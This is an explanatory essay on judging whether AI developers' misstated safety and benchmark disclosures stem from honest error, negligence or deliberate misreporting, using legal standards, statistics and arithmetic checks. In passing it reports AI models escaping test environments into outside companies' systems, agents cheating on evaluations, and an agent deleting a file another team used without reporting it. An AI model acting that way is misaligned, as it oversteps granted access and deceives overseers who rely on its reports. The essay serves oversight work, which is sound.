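# Telling honest error from deliberate misreporting in AI developers' safety disclosures

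## What AI developers disclose, and how error, carelessness and deceit differ

AI developers publish the results of tests on their own models, judgements about how dangerous the models are, and accounts of how well the company has followed its own safety rules. Some of these claims are misstatements, meaning that they are false or misleading, whatever the cause. A misstatement may come from a bug that a careful team missed, from sloppy work, from publishing only the convenient results, or from a lie. The cause matters because a lie may warrant prosecution, whereas a bug needs a correction, and a false accusation of lying harms people who only made a mistake. The analyst who has to judge the cause is usually outside the company and sees little beyond what it chose to publish.

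### What there is to read

The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capability tests, safety tests and risk conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Less favourably, it also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that developers read for signs of misbehaviour.

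Developers sometimes correct their cards after publication. Nineteen days after Astra's card appeared, OpenAI revised its scores on HealthBench, a medical test, and gave a misconfiguration as the reason. The change-log entry omits the old figures, so a reader without a saved copy cannot tell from it whether the original scores were too high or too low. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication, changing the effort setting at which Fable was reported to have done best on one test. Small errors like this are common in documents this long.

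Claims about ability mostly reach the public as benchmark tables, which list a developer's scores on standard tests beside those of competitors. The Michael Dukakis Institute describes one from Astra's launch, in which OpenAI reported 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. So a developer will sometimes publish a comparison it loses. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and readers can't tell from the empty cell whether it never ran the test on that model or withheld the result.

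A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what safeguards each risk level requires. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking applies if a model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. A framework sets the standard for later claims, but the developer can change that standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and that Anthropic has concluded its models may give attackers significant help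 but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new definition more closely matches the threat it has in mind. An analyst who reads only that the models are "below the threshold" will miss this change.

In a statement of compliance, a company reports whether it kept its own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

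Risk reports go further than system cards because they cover a company's models and safeguards together and argue for an overall verdict. For example, one heading in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) reads "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Such a verdict rests on a long chain of sub-claims, only some of which outsiders can test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though they state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

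Incident reports describe what went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later it added that it had not identified any other activity of similar severity or scale. The reliability of that statement depends on how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Anthropic then reviewed its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had entered real organisations' systems. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other cases.

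### Two directions of flattering error

Whether a wrong score makes a developer look better depends on the test. Customers and investors pay for ability, so they welcome a high score in coding or science. Regulators and the public fear that people could misuse the same ability, so a low score on weapons or hacking tests reassures them. A low score can also spare the company the cost of extra safeguards. Developers want to appeal to both audiences. OpenAI, for example, presented Astra as both its most intelligent and its most aligned system, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported.

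Elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or training, affects scores on both ordinary benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests. A company has every reason to elicit hard when it is chasing a benchmark record, but it has a reason to stop early when it tests for weapons knowledge. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that some of its framework tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Gaps like that lower a dangerous-capability score, which suits the company, but a hurried team with no intent to mislead would leave the same gaps. Anthropic said that its internal report had recorded the gaps and that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

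Some high scores can both hurt and help a developer. Hacking ability, for example, alarms regulators but attracts buyers who want their own systems tested. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks in its headline whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing". The analyst should therefore write down whether a higher or lower score favours the developer before looking at the error, because otherwise almost any error will look self-serving.

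Competition strengthens both incentives. Benchmark tables list rivals side by side, and a few points decide who leads. In safety work, the pressure comes from delay and expense. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its controls, which it said came "at the cost of research velocity". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. A company that holds back while others sell may lose customers, and a reassuring test result is one way to avoid holding back. Anthropic's pause also shows that a developer can act against this pressure.

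*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies under evaluation, in AI as in other industries, have strong incentives to game audits and shape how the results appear. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (full reporting). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated, but only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources and 0.15 on how the company had chosen and paid them. The scores measure how thorough the reports were, not how honest, but they suggest that readers of that period's reports could rarely check for the influences that would matter most.

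### One wrong number, six explanations

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 60% of a set of 200 laboratory problems relevant to biological weapons. The company reports a score of 104 out of 200, or 52%, in the system card and releases the model without the safeguards. Later an independent laboratory runs the same test and gets 132, or 66%. The published score was 28 answers too low, and the error favored the company by putting the model below the threshold.

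The misstatement may have been an honest error, meaning that the people who made it believed it and had taken reasonable care to be accurate. Suppose the marking program failed on an unusual answer format and rejected 28 correct answers. The team checked ten randomly chosen answers by hand, as it normally did. None of the 28 were among those ten, which had about a one-in-five chance of happening.

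Suppose instead that nobody checked the marking program's output, although any competent team would have, and nobody suspected a fault. That is negligence, because the team sincerely believed its result but didn't take enough care. The line between negligence and honest error isn't sharp. Even when the team did check, a critic could fairly argue that ten answers were too few for such an important decision.

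Recklessness means making a claim despite knowing there is a serious chance that it is false. Here, an engineer writes to the team two days before release that the marks look wrong, and the manager publishes the 52% figure anyway without checking. The manager knows that the figure may well be false, but not that it is.

Motivated reasoning is harder to classify. The team first gets 66% and dislikes it. It searches for faults in the test, finds arguable reasons to reject 28 answers as lucky guesses, and stops once the score is safely under 60%. Nobody would have searched if the first result had been 52%. Everyone involved may sincerely believe the final figure, but this is still not honest error, because the team looks for faults only when it dislikes the score. It becomes recklessness if a colleague points out the double standard and the others carry on.

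In selective disclosure, every published number is true, but some results are left out. For example, a company might find that its model scores 52% working alone and 66% with a search tool, and publish only the lower figure. The omission may be innocent, for instance if the staff thought the tool was irrelevant to the threat. If they left out the higher figure to make the model seem safer than it is, the omission is strategic misreporting. This means knowingly stating, shading or arranging results so that readers form a more favourable belief than the evidence supports. The plainest form is knowing falsehood, such as measuring 66%, believing that result, and reporting 52%.

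The sentence in the system card could be identical in all six cases. The cases differ in the order of events and who knew what. Most of that is recorded in internal messages and logs, which outsiders seldom see unless a whistleblower or a lawsuit, such as California's against OpenAI, reveals them.

Even a detailed correction can leave much unresolved, as one from Anthropic shows. In August 2026 the company revised its February rating of the chemical and biological risk from its models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, and Anthropic wrote that the February report "did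 not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

On this account the February rating was sincere, and the missing logs help explain why nobody noticed the gap in the filters. But the rating may not have been careful. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and a routine inventory of where the filters were running would probably have exposed the gap. Negligence fits the published facts at least as well as honest error does. Recklessness would require that someone knew in February that the filters might be off, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone did.

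### Where four fields draw the line

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk (California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, subdivision (e)). A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own framework, which was the issue when critics accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an inflated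 coding score would normally fall outside the clause.

The prohibition does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed its claim but had no reasonable basis for it is not exempt. The negligent team in the invented case could thus break the law without intending to mislead. Anthropic's February rating came out after the law took effect, so it would raise the same questions of whether the step from "very low" to "low" is material and whether it was reasonable to leave out the contractor platforms.

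Legislators added the exemption late, one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opposition, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says the penalty applies per violation and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. One objection to the clause is that liability for false statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. The law reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but interviews and blog posts remain voluntary, so the objection still partly applies to them.

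US federal policy on research misconduct sets a higher threshold. It covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct requires proof that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly; negligence is not enough. The policy governs federally funded research, so it mostly doesn't apply to a company testing its own product with its own money. Its definition of falsification is still useful for AI disclosures, because it includes leaving out data or results so that the record misrepresents the research.

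Auditors of company accounts use a simpler division. Under US auditing standards, a misstatement is fraud if the action behind it was intentional, and otherwise it is error. Auditors must look for material misstatements of either kind, but they leave the legal question of fraud to the courts. According to the standards, intent is hard to establish when a figure is an estimate, because an unreasonable estimate may be a mistake or a deliberate distortion. The same difficulty applies to most AI risk ratings, which are also estimates.

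Securities law protects investors, and its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, requires scienter, a mental state that includes intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence is not enough. Federal appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, generally defined as an extreme departure from ordinary care where the danger of misleading people was known or obvious. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements, but a half-truth can.

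The invented 52% score would fare as follows, supposing that the error is material and that each set of rules covers the company.

| Explanation | SB 53 | Research misconduct | Auditing | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Exempt | Excluded | Error | No liability |
| Negligence | Possible violation | Not misconduct | Error | No liability |
| Recklessness | Violation | Misconduct | Fraud only if intent is shown | Liability if the lapse is extreme |
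| Motivated reasoning | Possible violation | Misconduct only if reckless | Error, unless the bias was intentional | Liability only if reckless |
| Selective disclosure | Violation if misleading and not exempt | Misconduct if the omission distorts the record and was at least reckless | Fraud if intentional | Liability for a half-truth with scienter |
| Knowing falsehood | Violation | Misconduct | Fraud | Liability |

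The fields disagree most about carelessness, so finding that a company broke the law is separate from finding that it lied. An analyst may have good evidence that a company violated SB 53 but almost none that it lied.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Securities courts also have to infer a state of mind from outside. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that investors who allege fraud must plead facts that make an inference of scienter (a culpable state of mind) at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Two ideas from statistics make such comparisons more exact.

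The base rate is the share of misstatements of a given kind that are deliberate, before anyone examines the particular case. If, for illustration, 10 of every 100 wrong safety claims were deliberate, the base rate would be 10%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the misstatement was deliberate than if it was honest. Suppose 10 of 100 misstatements are deliberate, and the company changes the wrong figure on its website without telling anyone in 6 of those 10 cases (60%) and in 18 of the other 90 (20%). The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Of the 24 cases with a silent edit, 6 are deliberate, so finding one raises the probability of deceit from 10% to 25%. A silent edit is therefore a red flag, a feature more common when misreporting is deliberate, but three-quarters of the companies that made one in this example did not intend to deceive.

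A general motive to look good is weak evidence of deceit, though motive features in most accusations. Every developer benefits from a flattering number, whether it came from a bug or a lie, so this motive has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds. A message showing that staff feared missing a launch date if the score passed 60% would be stronger evidence, because it is less likely to exist if the error was a marking fault that nobody had noticed.

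## Testing a claim against an independent measurement

The most direct check on a published score is for someone outside the company to measure the same thing. The two results often differ for mundane reasons, such as a different model version or a shorter time limit, so most of the work is making sure both sides ran the same test.

### Preparing the comparison

The analyst should start by saving a dated copy of the claim, including its footnotes, because otherwise a critic and the company could argue about different versions without noticing. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, listed a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate had changed to 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and was back at 4.2%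 by the following evening. Over the same period, the score that OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Other edits raised Anthropic's scores. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so the page showed its best estimates.

Next, the analyst specifies the conditions of the test, including the version of the model and whether its safeguards are on. The developer may have tested a different version from the one it released, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports hacking tests run with the safeguards switched off, so its results don't describe the product that the public uses.

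The two measurements must also use the same questions, which can change when a benchmark is updated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a page by the research institute that maintains FrontierMath, records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board after the update, though the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An analyst who checked an old claim against the new version would find a gap that the developer did not cause.

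A model's tools can affect its score even more. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra at 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with the standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools) and at 99.9% with a more powerful one. Computing time has similar effects. In the launch-day edits, OpenAI changed its score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, and said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

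The last thing to compare is the scoring rule, which covers how many tries the model gets and what happens when a run fails. Epoch AI had network trouble while testing Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and 8 of the 48 attempts hit errors that generally led to a mark of "incorrect". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses this beside the resulting score of 2%. The outside figure can therefore be wrong too, and here the error would make the developer look worse.

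When a developer leaves out one of these conditions, the analyst should ask for it and keep a record of the request. Meanwhile, an outsider can run the test at the weakest and strongest plausible settings. If the published score falls between the two results, it is consistent with the evidence but unconfirmed, and the analyst should say so instead of guessing the missing setting. On ARC-AGI-3, that range would be so wide that almost any claimed score would fall within it. A score above the range needs explaining, although the developer may have used an internal set-up that nobody outside can reproduce.

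### How large a gap can chance produce?

Even two perfectly matched tests will rarely give identical scores. Suppose a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly. The standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score would typically stray from the model's true success rate on questions of that kind. With two measurements, p₁ on n₁ questions and p₂ on n₂, the standard error of the difference is

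√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The two-sample z-test divides the gap, p₁ − p₂, by its standard error. If the true rates are equal, the result, z, falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in twenty, so analysts usually doubt that chance alone explains a value outside that range.

In the hypothetical biological weapons test, the two scores of 104 and 132 out of 200 (52% and 66%) differ by 14 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 4.9 points, so z is 2.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 250 comparisons. The z-score doesn't show whether a marking fault or a lie caused the gap.

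The 9.8-point fall in Fable's FrontierMath score is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI keeps 41 problems private in that tier, so the fall amounts to four problems, and z is only 1.2.

If the developer doesn't disclose the number of questions, the analyst can use the formula to calculate how many the test would need for the reported change to be statistically significant. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Each run would need about 475 questions for a change from 4.2% to 2% to reach a z of 1.96. With fewer, the drop could easily be noise.

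### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that existing systems scored under 2% on FrontierMath and that OpenAI was seeing over 25% internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing time per question. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* compares this with Epoch AI's own test of the released model in April 2025, which gave a score of around 10%.

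OpenAI's exact score in December was 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. With those counts, the standard errors are 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch AI's, which combine to 3.7. The gap of 15.2 points is about 4.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in 27,000 comparisons. The count of 180 is uncertain, partly because no whole number of correct answers out of 180 gives 25.2%, so OpenAI may have averaged several runs. The conclusion hardly depends on that count, since the gap would still be 3.2 standard errors if OpenAI had used only 100 problems.

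So something other than luck explains the gap between the two results. Epoch AI offered three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, it may have used more computing time, or the gap may have come from the different problem sets. The problem sets probably can't explain all of it. If the later set contained all 180 earlier problems, and o3 failed all the added ones, its 45 or so correct answers would still come to about 15.5% of 290. As for computing time, Epoch AI's limit on how much text a model could work with may have held o3 back. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran into it.

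ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the public o3 was also a different model from the December preview and had less computing time available. On ARC Prize's own puzzles, the preview scored 76% at its lower computing setting and 88% at its higher one, while the public model scored 53% at medium effort, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. This large drop on a separate organisation's test supports OpenAI's explanation. Some of the drop may have another cause, since OpenAI said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

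The best evidence against deceit is that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. A company trying to hide the gap would be less likely than an honest one to publish that figure. Chen also disclosed that the high score was internal and came from extreme settings. The comparison with rivals is easier to criticise, because listeners couldn't tell how much computing time the rivals had used to score 2%. That could mislead an ordinary viewer even if every number was true. On the public record, the 25% figure looks like a real result that OpenAI promoted more heavily than the one its customers would get, and the evidence falls well short of showing that OpenAI fabricated it.

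The same pattern appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32%, obtained with a programming tool, with Epoch AI's score of 11%. The essay's author, an experienced competitor in mathematics contests, first thought the nature of the problems mattered more than elicitation. The author then added that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, attributed OpenAI's results to far longer reasoning than users could get.

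### Who owned the test

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's role publicly, and many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know about that role.

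This made contamination possible, where test questions or answers reach a model through its training and raise its score. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Glazer said at the time that he believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Such a test compares a model's score on problems whose answers the developer has seen with its score on those it hasn't. The method is sound, but 50 problems are too few to detect subtle contamination. For a model scoring about 25%, the standard error of the difference between its scores on 50 hidden problems and 250 others is 6.7 points, so only a gap above 13 points could be distinguished from chance.

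Payment can also compromise the outside tester. In this case Epoch AI published a figure less than half its funder's headline claim, which counts in Epoch's favour. Other evaluators disclose their ties in advance. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. An analyst should record such ties next to the measurement, particularly when the tester's result clears a donor's employer.

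### Do developers inflate their scores in general?

One disputed model is weak evidence of how common inflated scores are. Epoch AI compared scores across eight developers using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It chose the best-performing model from each developer that it had tested itself. For each model, it subtracted its own score from the published score and divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. This one-sample z-test treats the published score as a fixed number with no noise.

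| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
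| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the gaps were small, and none came near 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

The result is evidence against large inflation but very weak evidence against small inflation. At a score of 80% on 198 questions, one standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or 2.8 points. Even if the published number had no noise, it would have to be about 5.6 points too high for the test to flag it. If both sides ran the questions once and the analyst used the two-sample test, a developer that inflated its score by 3 points would have only about a 12% chance of being caught, rising to 80% at around 10 points. Leads in benchmark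 tables are often only a few points, so the inflation most worth attempting is also the hardest to detect with this test.

Many outsiders also run GPQA, so a developer inclined to cheat would run less risk of being caught on an internal benchmark, which Epoch AI's comparison doesn't cover.

Question-level data would make the test much more sensitive. The formulas above treat the two scores as if they came from separate samples of questions, although both sides used the same 198. Suppose the developer reports 166 correct answers and an outsider gets 158. The two-sample z is 1.0, so the gap of 4 percentage points is unremarkable. Now suppose that both publish their marks for every question, and that they differ on only 12. The developer's run was right on 10 of those and the outsider's on 2. If only chance were at work, the 12 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as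 lopsided as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time, which makes the same gap suspicious.

The marks also help identify the cause of a discrepancy. If all 10 questions have answers in an unusual format, the cause is probably a difference in the marking programs. Repeated runs help too, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Developers could release such marks under code numbers without revealing the questions.

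### Why low scores are harder to check

If a developer claims a score of 25% and an outsider gets 10%, the outsider has a discrepancy to investigate. Agreement proves much less than it seems to when both get 10% on a test of weapons knowledge, because both may have used weak elicitation. A developer can therefore report a misleadingly low score without publishing a false number.

A model's chance of success depends on how many attempts are counted. If a model completes a laboratory task in 15% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is closer to the real danger if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a working answer. The two hacking scores for GPT-5.6 Sol also suit different purposes. OpenAI had a fair reason to prefer 5.5% in a comparison for customers,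 who couldn't buy the higher reasoning level that produced the 11.5% score. But 11.5% is more relevant to judging what the model could do if staff or a thief used it.

An outsider can challenge a low score on a dangerous-capability test by trying harder to draw out the capability. A much higher score would undermine the conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold, even though the developer did measure what it reported. But most outsiders can't switch off the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests, so their own low scores may reflect refusals rather than a lack of capability. Only testers with special access, such as AISI, can avoid this problem.

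Anyone with the system card can compare how much effort a developer put into different evaluations. OpenAI said in its Astra announcement that its evaluation scores were "the maximum at any effort". If a developer used maximum effort to set coding records, an analyst should check whether it did the same for weapons tests, how many tries it allowed, and whether scores were still rising when it stopped. Unequal effort is grounds for suspicion, though separate teams with separate budgets could produce it innocently.

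High scores from outside evaluators also need checking, because models sometimes cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating attempted it, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. An analyst who skips this step could accuse a developer of understating an ability that the model doesn't have.

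### Comparing developers on the same test

Developers make claims about cheating by AI agents, and outsiders can now compare companies on it. *Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

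OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Repeats of one scenario tend to produce similar results, so the most cautious approach is to count each scenario as a single observation. On that basis, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is still about six standard errors. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon is only 0.6, so the tracker's published averages don't show which of those two cheats less. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also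 prevents outsiders from checking its marking. Outside checks matter because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out. That paper instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

The ranking can depend on the test. OpenAI's model did better on Gray Swan's tracker, but Anthropic's did better on AISI's hacking tasks. In those tasks, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), compared with 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent and Mythos Preview also had 475, the z-score for the difference is 3.1. Both results can be right, since AISI tested older models and counted attempts to break the rules of a hacking exercise. A developer that advertises its model as the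 least likely to cheat should therefore name the test, the version and the rival models. An analyst should check the claim against that test before looking for one on which the model does worse.

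## Checking whether the published numbers are arithmetically possible

Outsiders who can't rerun a test can still check whether its reported score is arithmetically possible, which takes little effort and no access to the model. No model can score exactly 50% on 41 questions, because that would require 20.5 correct answers. The same reasoning showed that OpenAI's 25.2% on FrontierMath could not have come from a single pass through 180 problems.

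### The GRIM test

Nick Brown and James Heathers published the method in 2017 under the name GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They built it for psychology, where participants often give whole-number ratings, such as 1 to 7. If 16 people give ratings, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/16. It can round to 5.19 or 5.25, but not 5.22. The same check works for a benchmark percentage if each question earns either one mark or none.

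To test a percentage, the analyst goes through four steps:

1. Find the number of questions, n, and note how many decimals the developer printed.
2. Multiply the percentage by n and divide by 100 to get the implied number of correct answers.
3. Take the whole numbers just below and just above that result, and turn each back into a percentage with the same rounding.
4. If neither one matches the published figure, no single run marked right or wrong could have produced it.

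Free software does this for long lists of figures, and scrutiny's *GRIM* is a guide to one such program.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals, but only 71 contained the right kind of data. Of those, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. The test was therefore reliable at finding errors in the cases they could check. It didn't show why the errors were there, and they never learned the reason for the other 12 articles.

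### Anthropic's BrowseComp correction

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark that asks AI agents to find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 questions, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6, one for the model working as a single agent and one for several agents working together. Both scores had appeared in the model's system card a month earlier. Anthropic had since improved its software for detecting cheating, and the new version found answers that the model had reached by unintended routes.

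| Set-up | Original score | Correct answers implied | Corrected score | Correct answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 83.97% | 1,063 | 83.73% | 1,060 |
| Several agents | 86.81% | 1,099 | 86.57% | 1,096 |

All four percentages are possible, and each score fell by exactly three answers, which agrees with Anthropic's account. The company wrote that it had found three more unintended solutions by the single agent and marked them wrong. For the group of agents, it wrote that it had found 11, blocked the leaked material and run those questions again, and that the agents still got eight right.

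A careless or invented explanation could easily have failed this check. The new single-agent score would have been 83.81% if Anthropic had struck out two answers and 83.65% if it had struck out four. The change log doesn't state the number of correct answers, so a reader has to work it out.

The arithmetic also shows that Anthropic used slightly different rules to correct the two scores. It marked the single agent's three flagged answers wrong but reran the group's 11 flagged questions. If it had marked those 11 answers wrong too, the group's corrected score would have been 85.94% instead of 86.57%. Rerunning the questions is defensible, since the agents could evidently solve most of them honestly, and Anthropic disclosed that it had done so.

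The improved software may have missed some cases. Anthropic also rechecked only its best-scoring single-agent configuration, so scores at other settings may still include answers of the same kind.

Two other corrections in the same change log are much harder to test. Anthropic lowered the model's score with tools on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% because better detection had found three more instances of cheating. That exam has 2,500 questions. If Anthropic used them all, losing one to four correct answers could have produced the same change, so the figures fit the explanation but are only weak evidence for it. Anthropic also lowered a score on MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning about images, from 70.7% to 70.6% and gave no cause. All four corrections lowered Anthropic's scores, but four are too few to establish a pattern.

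### How the test loses its power

On a benchmark with n questions, possible scores are 100/n percentage points apart. On BrowseComp that is about 0.08 points, so a score printed to two decimals can take only 1,267 of the 10,001 values between 0.00% and 100.00%. A percentage made up at random would have about a 13% chance of being possible. If a BrowseComp score is rounded to one decimal, the test can't detect a made-up number, because every value from 0.0% to 100.0% matches at least one whole number of correct answers.

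| Benchmark | Questions | Share of values possible, one decimal | Share of values possible, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's hardest tier, private problems | 41 | 4% | 0.4% |
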